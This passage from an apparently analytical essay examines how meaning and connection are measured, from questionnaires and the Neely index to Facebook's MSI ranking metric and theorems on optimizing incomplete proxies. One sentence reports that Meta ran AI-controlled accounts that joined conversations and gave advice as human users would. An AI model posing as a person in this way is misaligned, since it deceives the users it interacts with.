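| Search | "I am searching for meaning in my life"; "I am always looking to find my life's purpose" |

Steger and colleagues first ask respondents to think about what makes their lives feel important, and tell them that there are no right or wrong answers. Respondents then rate each statement from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). This partly answers Nguyen's complaint, because respondents supply the content themselves even though the form of the answer is standard. One person may be thinking of her children and another of his allotment.

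The new scale corrected a serious fault in older ones. The Purpose in Life Test, then the most widely used, mixed meaning with mood by including statements about topics such as suicidal thoughts, and in one earlier study its scores correlated at −0.78 with negative feelings. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) When Steger and colleagues gave both scales to the same people, the older test had an average correlation of 0.70 with life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism, compared with 0.44 for the new presence subscale. Presence scores were also unrelated to a measure of how much people want to look good to others.

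Seventy participants took the questionnaire twice, a month apart, and their presence scores correlated at 0.70. Each also got at least three friends or relatives to fill it in as they thought the participant would. This is the most interesting check because it doesn't rely on one person's account. Agreement was modest, with participants' own presence scores correlating with the ratings from friends and relatives at 0.28 the first time and 0.39 the second. Both figures are well above chance, but at the first session presence scores were more closely related to participants' own ratings of life satisfaction (0.41) than to the ratings from friends and relatives. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since a sense of purpose is hard to see from outside, and some probably reflects a habit of answering all such questions cheerfully or gloomily.

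A later study, *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Schutte, Wissing and colleagues, 2016), used the answers of 601 adults in South Africa, Australia and New Zealand to estimate how hard each statement is to agree with. Most respondents had high levels of meaning, and the presence subscale was poor at telling such people apart. A platform that added meaning to already meaningful lives might therefore see no change in the score. One of the five presence statements, "My life has no clear purpose", also fitted badly with the rest, although Steger's team had favored negative wording to catch people who agree with everything.

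Schutte and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same underlying level of meaning answer a statement differently because they belong to different groups. They found none by gender, age or education, but they did find it between countries for several presence statements. The search subscale showed no such differences once the researchers had merged some of its answer options, but its relation to the presence subscale varies between cultures. In Steger's American samples, people with higher presence scores had slightly lower search scores. In *Positive childhood experiences and life satisfaction among Chinese college students*, the two scores had a positive correlation of 0.72, and *Influence mechanisms of health Qigong embodied experience on meaning in life* reports one of 0.55 among older adults in China. A high search score may therefore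 indicate slightly less meaning in an American sample but more meaning in a Chinese one.

This is the loss of context that Nguyen describes, but researchers detected it using the questionnaire's own data. They can sometimes correct it by dropping a statement or estimating its difficulty separately for each country. A company that counts replies has no comparable way to learn that a reply means different things in different countries.

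### Loneliness and connection

The standard instrument for connection, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, measures the lack of it. Daniel Russell, Letitia Anne Peplau and Mary Ferguson published the scale in 1978, and Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) gave it its current form. It has 20 questions about how often respondents feel, for example, that they lack companionship, are "in tune" with the people around them, or have people to turn to. Answers score from 1 ("never") to 4 ("always"), with the scoring reversed for positive questions, so totals run from 20 to 80. None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which many people are reluctant to apply to themselves.

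Russell tested the third version of the scale on students, nurses, teachers and elderly people. Answers to different questions agreed closely (a consistency coefficient of 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 is the maximum), and total scores a year apart correlated at 0.73. Scores also correlated with other measures of loneliness and with the quality of people's relationships. In the original study, students who had volunteered for a loneliness clinic scored well above other students, which is reassuring because volunteering was itself a sign that something was wrong. For large surveys, Mary Elizabeth Hughes and colleagues (2004) cut the scale to three questions, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Scores on the short form correlated at 0.82 with the longer scale.

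Low loneliness is not quite the same as connection, though. A contented hermit might get the same score as the mother of a close family. Connection also has two sides, but only one answers the questionnaire. A man who feels that his colleagues understand him will report little loneliness, even if they have been avoiding him. Researchers could question both sides, as Steger's team did with participants and their friends, but that costs more and requires the participant's help.

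### The Neely index

The University of Southern California's Neely Center asks about connection on particular services for its *Social Media Index*. It surveys a nationally representative panel of American adults several times and asks users of each service four yes-or-no questions about the previous 28 days. One is whether they have "experienced a meaningful connection with others" there, such as by exchanging emotional support or bonding over shared experiences. The others are whether they learned something useful, saw content that is bad for the world, or were personally affected by something negative.

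The first wave of the Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) found that 47.5% of people who texted and 45.4% of those who used FaceTime reported a meaningful connection, compared with 8.7% of YouTube users and 4.1% of Pinterest users. Matt Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* that by January 2025, more than half the users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging reported a meaningful connection, and the three services were statistically tied for first place. YouTube, Pinterest, Reddit, X and Nextdoor were tied for last. Since 2023, the share had risen by 11.6 percentage points on WhatsApp, 6.7 on FaceTime, 6.2 on Snapchat, and 4.5 on both Instagram and texting. The largest fall was 4.8 points on Nextdoor, within the margin of error.

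The ranking is plausible, which is some evidence that the question works. People text those they already know, and they go to Pinterest for things like kitchen tiles. But because the figures reflect what people use each service for, it would be a mistake to read them as grades for the companies' algorithms. FaceTime, for example, doesn't rank content at all and scores near the top.

A single yes-or-no question also gives researchers little to check its answers against. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Advancing technological intelligence to improve the human-technology relationship* reports that by mid-2024, the gap between the least and most educated Americans in reporting meaningful connections online had widened from 27.8% to 34.2%. Educated people may find more connection online, or they may be readier to call an exchange "meaningful". A test for differential item functioning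 could help separate these explanations, but it requires several questions on the same subject. AI accounts add a newer ambiguity. Motyl notes that Meta has run AI-controlled accounts that joined conversations and gave advice as human users would. Someone comforted by one of these accounts might answer yes in good faith, although no other person was involved.

Nothing suggests that any platform ranks its feed by the index, so for now it can serve as a held-out measure. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment with altered feeds, has used the index's questions this way. But the Neely Center says that people inside technology companies read the index widely, and quotes a director at Nextdoor who had found it useful in internal arguments. The index is a published ranking of platforms, the kind of metric Nguyen worries about, and it will be a less independent check if companies start to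 compete on it.

### Whether validation shows what it claims to show

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), a paper about measures of well-being, Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron dispute the psychometric reply's assumption that a scale measures what it is named for if it passes the usual tests. They accept the logic of collecting many kinds of evidence about a measure and checking whether they fit together. But they argue that researchers avoid theory in practice, looking mostly at how questionnaires correlate with one another and paying little attention to what philosophers and others have worked out about the nature of well-being.

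A family of scales can show all the expected correlations and still miss the same thing. Suppose a new recruit to a cult strongly agrees that his life has a clear purpose. He is satisfied with his life, gives the same answers a month later, and has friends, also in the cult, who confirm his answers. His answers would pass each of the tests that Steger's team used. More correlations will not show whether his life is meaningful or only feels that way, because that depends on what meaning is.

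Psychologists can fairly answer that they use theory earlier, when they write the questions. Steger's group first reviewed the existing theories of meaning. They criticized the Purpose in Life Test for building in particular values, such as excitement and responsibility, so that only people who shared those values could score high. They left the criteria to the respondent and defended this as a theoretical choice. The scores therefore measure only a person's sense of meaning, so anyone who thinks the recruit is mistaken about his life needs other evidence.

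The limited claim may be enough for testing a feed. If a company split its users at random and one group later reported a weaker sense of meaning, the company could not dismiss the result because philosophers disagree about meaning. Alexandrova and Haybron's criticism also does little to support the in-principle view. They want measures with more thought behind them, which would make no sense if nobody could produce such measures.

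### Letting each person choose the questions

Standard questionnaires have a cost that psychologists acknowledge. *Beyond Presence and Search* describes them as trading depth for simplicity. One method goes the other way. Ciaran O'Boyle and colleagues in Dublin developed the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, or SEIQoL, and used it in *Individual quality of life in patients undergoing hip replacement* (1992). An interviewer asks the patient to name the five areas of life that matter most to them, to rate how each is going from 0 (as bad as possible) to 100 (as good as possible), and to show how much each matters. In a later, simpler version, the patient does this last part by adjusting the colored segments of a disk until their sizes look right. The weights add up to 100%, and the overall score is

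score = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of area *i* and rᵢ is its rating. Here are the answers of an invented woman in March, and again in June after her choir has closed.

| Area | Rating in March | Weight in March | Rating in June | Weight in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | 80 | 30% | 80 | 50% |
| The choir | 40 | 25% | 0 | 5% |
| Health | 60 | 20% | 60 | 20% |
| Work | 70 | 15% | 70 | 15% |
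| The garden | 90 | 10% | 90 | 10% |

In March her score is 0.30 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.10 × 90 = 65.5. By June one rating has fallen and the others are unchanged, but her score has risen to 71.5 because she now cares less about singing and more about her sister. With the March weights it would have fallen to 55.5. Researchers call such a change of standards a *response shift*. The score would be the same whether she has found out what matters to her, which is the adjustment Nguyen values, or is making the best of a loss.

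SEIQoL answers much of Nguyen's complaint, because the woman chose the areas and weights herself and can change them at the next interview. But the form is still fixed, so she must name exactly five areas. The formula also lets a good year in the garden make up for a bad one with her sister, which she might find absurd. A distant reader who sees only her score of 65.5 can't tell which areas she chose or how she weighted them.

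Scores from this method are not comparable between people. A man who named his three children, his faith and his job might also score 65.5, but averaging the two scores would combine measurements of different things. Researchers can still ask whether each person's life went better or worse by that person's own standards, provided they decide in advance whether to use the weights from March or June. A platform interested only in connection could keep just the areas that involve other people, but someone would then have to decide whether work counts, which would reintroduce a standard definition. The method also requires an interview, while the Neely question takes a few seconds to answer. A company could afford a few thousand interviews a year, but not one for every user.

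### What a sample can detect

Researchers can measure people's sense of meaning and connection as long as nobody is trying to raise the scores, though more reliably for groups than for individuals. In Steger's sample, presence scores had a standard deviation of 5.6 on a scale from 5 to 35, and scores taken a month apart had a correlation of 0.70. If all the change over that month was noise, one person's score would have to change by 1.96 × √2 × 5.6 × √(1 − 0.70), or about 8.5 points, before a researcher could be 95% confident that the change was real. A new feed changes few people's sense of meaning that much.

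Most of this noise averages out in a large enough group. Ranking changes rarely shift broad measures of well-being by more than 0.05 standard deviations, which would be 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that half of users answer with yes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two randomly chosen groups, a researcher would need about 6,300 people in each, and an effect half as large would take four times as many. The first wave of the Neely index had 1,965 respondents in all, spread over many services, but a large platform could survey 6,300 of its users in an afternoon.

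Such a survey could show that one version of a feed left people feeling more connected than another, but not which posts were responsible. Ranking posts requires that information, mostly for users who have never answered a survey.

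## The argument from poor proxies: Facebook's meaningful social interactions metric

Facebook faced this problem at the end of 2017. It wanted to order every user's feed by how much meaningful contact each post would produce, but it could survey only a sample of users. Its staff asked the sample which interactions mattered to them, then used the answers to assign points to actions that software could count for everyone. The resulting metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), is the main example supporting the poor-proxy view. It is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave many internal documents to the US authorities in 2021.

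### Two reasons for the change

Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced in January 2018 that the feed would favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the aim was to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other. He presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

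The internal documents show a second reason, which was the company's fear that users would eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* reports that likes, comments and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Facebook's teams never established why, though they suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out ordinary people. In a training video, one employee mentioned an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

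Both reasons may have been sincere. They supported the same change in January 2018, so the launch isn't evidence of which one mattered more to the company.

### How staff set the points

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes a December 2017 note in which staff explained how they had chosen the weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". They also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The second method measures how much people post, which was Facebook's worry, not whether they feel closer to anyone.

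The weights for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invitation. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly words). Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

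The survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the formula gave more weight to the type. The type of interaction could change a score by a factor of 30, while whether the person was a friend or a stranger changed it by a factor of about three. A stranger's long comment therefore scored 9 points, more than the 5 points for a "love" reaction from a sister.

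In a hypothetical example, one post is a family photo and another starts a quarrel about a local school. Only friends of the person posting respond to each.

| | Family photo | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, at 1 point | 60 × 1 = 60 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Angry reactions, at 5 points | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Significant comments, at 30 points | 4 × 30 = 120 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Total | 180 | 1,310 |

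The quarrel scores more than seven times as high as the photo. A live ranker uses predictions rather than final counts, but the better its predictions, the more reliably it will put the quarrel first. Even if strangers had written everything under the quarrel, the discount for strangers would leave it with 0.3 × 1,310 = 393, still more than the photo. Setting the weight of angry reactions to zero only lowers the quarrel's score to 1,210, almost all of it from comments.

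The formula was based on who wrote to whom and roughly how much they wrote, but not on what they said. "You should be ashamed of yourself" counted as significant because it has six words, while "Thinking of you" was too short at three. The formula had no term for goodwill or for whether either person was glad of the exchange, and without goodwill, forty comments are no sign that people matter to each other. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

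Facebook staff could have measured some of this. The directory of leaked documents in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes a later survey about individual comments and a plan to stop counting bullying as meaningful interaction.

### What happened to the feed

MSI worked for about a year by the measures Facebook's managers watched most closely. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. An internal note from November 2019 reported gains in revenue and in the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two findings about time may differ because one covers the whole platform and the other only the News Feed. Facebook seems to have sacrificed little, since daily use and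 revenue both rose.

Facebook also moved away from the metric in places where it reduced usage. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where they mixed MSI with recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". If Facebook had valued the metric mainly for connection, it would presumably have asked whether Indian users felt more connected.

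The evidence about users' experience is mixed. Many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse, and that year's large survey of well-being found no difference. On the positive side, one memo recorded that users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and that such posts were also more trustworthy. The part of the formula that dealt with relationships apparently captured something that mattered. Hagey and Horwitz report that the weight on comments and reshares did more harm than this part did good.

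Much of the harm came through people who write posts for a living. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti also had a commercial reason to object, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found that November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, and a provocative story may attract clicks and insults independently.

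Political parties described a similar effect. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own nastiness. But these accounts are more credible because they are embarrassing to the parties, and because the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

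Outsiders have had to rely on public data. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) cites data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that engagement was 50% higher in early 2019 than in 2018 and that "angry" was the most common reaction to political content. It adds that divisive stories might have risen without Facebook's help. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) say in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* that changes in how Facebook rated content may have doubled the shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019.

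A more recent study, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), suggests a less obvious mechanism. It compares three large changes to the feed between 2016 and 2021 and finds that the one in January 2018 altered the feed's composition most. That change removed from the feed a great deal of nonpolitical material that few people had engaged with, posted by Pages (the accounts of businesses, publishers and public figures). Political posts probably survived because people argue about them. Removing nonpolitical material such as recipes can therefore make a feed angrier on average, even if people write no more angry posts than before.

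### The repairs Facebook made and refused

If bad weights caused the trouble, better weights should have reduced it. Facebook's changes to the weight of the "angry" reaction are a fair test of this. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook cut the weight from five likes to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Afterwards, the company's data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

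Facebook gave the same weight to all five new emoji rather than singling out anger, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the consequences were unintended. Anger was also the rarest reaction. At five points each, the 429 million angry reactions in a typical week would have come to about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. Angry reactions did harm because they were concentrated on bad posts, as staff had established by 2019. A proposal to cut the weight began circulating that July, but the company dropped it at the last minute because it was wary of treating some emotions differently from others. That caution, rather than greed alone, can explain why a bad weight stayed in place for another year, since removing it turned out to have no downside.

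Revenue is a better explanation in the case of "downstream MSI". This part of the algorithm ranked a post higher in someone's feed if other people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. What a woman saw from her cousin therefore depended partly on how strangers were expected to react to it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending it. After a meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

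Hagey and Horwitz plausibly take this to mean that Zuckerberg put engagement first. The wording is also a good example of what Nguyen calls application capture. Facebook had adopted MSI to stand for connection between people. By 2020, anyone proposing to stop the formula from rewarding strangers' arguments had to show that the change wouldn't lower the score that same formula produced.

In August 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for such sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. Facebook then showed people less news overall, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). This reduced the material on which the metric did worst but did not produce a better metric.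 Meta, as the company is now called, still ranks posts partly by predicted comments and conversations, alongside surveys about whether a post was worth people's time.

In defense of MSI, a Facebook spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Both statements may be true, but staff had complained that the change rewarded divisive posts, not that it created division, and the benefits of time with friends don't show that MSI measured it. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking and argued that some researchers' proposals involve trade-offs worse than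 the problem. The accusation of cherry-picking has some merit, since the public has seen memos about Facebook's experiments but not the full data. The argument about trade-offs doesn't apply to the angry reaction, where no trade-off appeared.

### Why an incomplete metric fails when pushed

Even a formula that scored goodwill would have left something else out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens when a system optimizes a metric that covers only some of what people value. Its result generalizes the earlier toy case of conversation and attentive reading.

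In the model, a state of the world has *L* attributes, and more of each is better. All of them draw on limited resources, such as users' attention, so at some point more of one means less of another. The metric includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the system raises the metric as far as possible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

If the system settles at a maximum, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could cut it slightly without lowering its score and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the metric includes. That would raise the score, so the system couldn't have been at a maximum.

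Their own illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), meaningful interactions (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total value is A + B + C + D, and the limit on resources is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers leave out well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, and they also choose to leave out diversity, so their metric is A + B. The path below fits this formula and starts from invented values for a chronological feed.

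| | A | B | C | D | Metric | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End, with floors at 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The metric is an excellent guide for the first half of the path. A test of a few weeks would correctly show success, so a company can test a metric before launch, as a Facebook spokeswoman says the company did three times with MSI, and still get a bad result two years later. The designers in this example also measure meaningful interactions without any error, so the bad result comes entirely from what they leave out.

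In the example, though, meaningful interaction keeps rising while the community suffers. For connection itself to fail, the attributes have to be ingredients of connection, such as how often people are in touch, how close they are and how much goodwill they show. MSI rewarded frequent contact heavily, closeness somewhat and goodwill not at all. The ingredients also compete for the same attention, since an hour spent following a quarrel can't be spent on a cousin's news.

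Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimization drives total value below any given level. First, going too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, as happens, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing benefits relative to the resources it requires. Second, the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough.

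The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the outcome depends heavily on the lowest level an attribute can reach. If diversity and well-being in the table could not fall below 3, the path would end with A and B at 6.4 each and a total value of 18.8, which is better than the start. Neth also objects that the first condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although metrics can surely fail on such scales too. His simpler condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. If this condition holds, pushing the metric all the way must leave people worse off than today. Goodwill seems to meet it, since few people would trade their present friendships for any number of comments written without goodwill. But like the original theorem, Neth's result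 concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon the decline will begin.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) presents a related theorem that shows how small the initial error can be. It describes a system that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long period with little reward. If the designers mistakenly assign the intermediate state a twentieth of the final reward, the system does best by staying there permanently. Comments are also a means to an end. Two old friends who use them to arrange a dinner and then put their phones away earn a platform fewer points than two who keep arguing.

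### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the metric rises, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to keep changing the metric. At each review, the designers include the attributes where an extra unit of resources would add the most value. In the table, these are revenue and interactions at the start, because there is so little of either. At the midway point, an extra unit would add the same value in all four attributes, and the designers should stop. Each round makes things better as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

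Facebook revised MSI repeatedly, so the idea is practical. But it did so slowly, and Neth doubts that anyone could follow the full procedure, because choosing the right attributes requires measuring them and knowing their true value. Designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest rule, under which designers use the best available metric, watch for signs that things are getting worse overall, and stop optimizing when they do. That requires only a rough held-out measure. Facebook had one in the summer of 2018, when users said their feeds were getting worse, but it kept optimizing.

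This mathematics doesn't depend on Elster's by-product states, so MSI's failure can be explained without them. But the theorem applies to every fixed metric that leaves out something important, even one much better than MSI. On this account, a platform can use metrics of connection safely only if someone keeps checking them against people's experience and has the authority to change them even when the numbers look good.

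### How each view reads the case

Defenders of the in-principle view argue that the problem went beyond a flawed formula. The Polish party and BuzzFeed began writing to attract comments, so the metric changed people's reasons for speaking as well as who heard them. A Facebook employee made a broader version of this point in a May 2018 internal presentation, which Cameron and colleagues published. The employee argued that because a good ranking algorithm hides the posts of friends who don't interest you, adding a friend has almost no downside. Friending then stops meaning "I care about you" and comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday." If the employee is right, this applies to any effective ranking, whatever the weights. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

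On the poor-proxy view, such explanations are unnecessary. Staff built the formula in about a month, gave the type of interaction far more weight than their own survey supported, and ignored what people said to each other. Some repairs worked when Facebook tried them, and Zuckerberg would accept another only if it protected the metric. The successful repairs reduced misinformation and violent content, but nobody has shown that they brought users closer together.

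The documents contain no good held-out measure of connection. Surveys about feed quality and general well-being are only indirect evidence. Merrill and Oremus mention experiments that came closer to one, in which Facebook showed some people more often to randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether the pairs stayed in touch. One researcher hypothesized that Facebook could make relationships closer, but Merrill and Oremus report no result.

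MSI's failure does little to favor either view, because it was likely under both. If every metric of connection fails once it is optimized, MSI was bound to fail. Even if good metrics can keep working, MSI was very likely to fail, because its hurried formula couldn't distinguish comfort from abuse and the company using it was worried about losing users. The case also can't show how much of the failure was due to the formula and how much to the revenue motive, because Facebook never ran a careful metric under the same commercial pressure, or the crude one without it.

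## Whether revenue decides which metrics survive

Zuckerberg had to weigh the trade-off personally when he refused a repair that would materially lower MSI, but most ranking changes never reach a chief executive. A team tests a change, checks a set of numbers, and launches or drops it. If those numbers mainly measure how much people use the service, the company will discard any metric of connection that reduces use, even if nobody decides against connection.

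### How a launch rule selects metrics

Teams usually test a new ranking formula by giving it to a random group of users for a week or two, then comparing that group's clicks and views with everyone else's. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in it. Retention matters to a platform funded by advertising because users who leave no longer see its advertisements.

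A two-week test can't measure long-run retention, so teams rely on short-run signs of it, which can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report that three weeks after YouTube ranked sensational, tabloid-like videos lower, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months the loss had become a gain relative to a comparison group. A company that decided at three weeks would have dropped a change that was good for its business. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, says it is hard to convince colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be beneficial in two years. Companies therefore abandon some good metrics too early, even when keeping them would have made money.

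Four invented changes show what happens to connection when a company launches whatever raises visits.

| Change | Effect on connection | Effect on visits | Launched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put close friends' posts first | Up | Up | Yes |
| Tell users when an old friend is in town | Up | Down, because they go out | No |
| Nag users to keep up a streak | Down | Up | Yes |
| Show more insults from strangers | Down | Down | No |

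Even if everyone on the team sincerely wanted users to be closer to their friends, the app would still nag users and not tell them about the visitor.

Much depends on whether the company treats retention as the goal or only as a veto. In a simple model, suppose that the effects of possible changes on connection and on visits both follow bell curves centered on zero, with correlation ρ. If the company launches every change that raises visits, the average launch shifts connection by about 0.8ρ standard deviations, so connection slowly improves when ρ is 0.3 and slowly declines when ρ is −0.3. If the company instead launches changes that raise connection, and rejects only those that reduce visits, connection rises in both cases. It rises more slowly than it would without the veto, which blocks about 40% of the helpful changes when ρ is 0.3 and about 60% when ρ is −0.3.

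Retention is also easier to measure than satisfaction, an advantage that has nothing to do with money. Software logs every visit, but measuring satisfaction takes a survey, and most ranking changes affect the answers too little to detect. An internal Facebook document cited by Cunningham and colleagues calls measures of sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Even the switch to MSI had insignificant or barely significant effects on whether users thought the News Feed showed them people who mattered to them. A manager with no interest in advertising would still struggle to make decisions using these measures.

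### What platforms know about retention

There is strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. Several platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time on the service and returned less often. Users in Twitter's group, which dated from 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But these experiments compared chronological feeds with the whole live ranking system, which includes much besides predicted engagement. They also measured only the effects on people reading the feed, not on those who post or on users' friends.

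Workshop participants thought that active kinds of engagement helped retention most. They rated a long comment above a short one, a share with added text above a bare share, and registering for an event above more casual actions. Facebook's MSI formula gave its highest scores to similar actions. A formula built purely to retain users might have looked a lot like one built for connection, so the weights alone don't show which Facebook wanted. But the participants were generalizing from experience. Finding the weights that maximize retention by experiment would take many large, long tests, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

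Adding measures of content quality seems to raise retention further. The best public evidence is the YouTube test and the Facebook experiment in which users whose feeds used fewer quality measures became less active after two years. In the Facebook experiment, measures against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements mattered most. People apparently tire of being tricked, but they may not tire of hostility in the same way. Cunningham argues that nudity, hate speech and partisan speech tend to attract users, who often express fairly positive attitudes towards such content when platforms ask. If he is right, a platform that selects for retention can reduce clickbait and still show users a lot of hostile content.

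The evidence on surveys about individual posts is much weaker. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute described such use as "far from pervasive" in a wider review, so the workshop probably drew companies with an unusual interest in the subject. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

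The workshop paper's abstract says that surveys can further increase retention, but the body reports mixed results. Several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, others had models that did not, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence. Even a correlation would not show that surveys increase retention, since people who like a service may both rate its posts more highly and return more often.

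Some platforms have also tried different survey questions until they found one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked its question about whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can look for an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial decision.

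### A question chosen because it predicts return

Meta has taken this kind of selection further by looking for a question whose answers predict whether people come back. For *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, who all worked at Meta, asked people straight after a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Other users got one of two rival questions, either whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests. The surveys ran in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, and each drew about 59,000 to 76,000 answers.

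The researchers then built a model to predict whether each person would watch videos on the platform the next day. They started with data on the person's past behavior, the video's subject and the person's reaction to it, then added the survey answers to see which question improved the predictions.

| Information in the model | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 |
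| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person who came back higher than one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The question about returning improved the predictions, especially for people who had left little other data, but asking whether the video had been worth their time did not.

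To use the winning question on everyone, the team trained a second model to predict who would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. Its output adjusts the ordinary ranking score:

final score = ordinary score + boost − demotion

A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, the video gets a demotion that grows as the probability falls. Videos in between keep their ordinary score.

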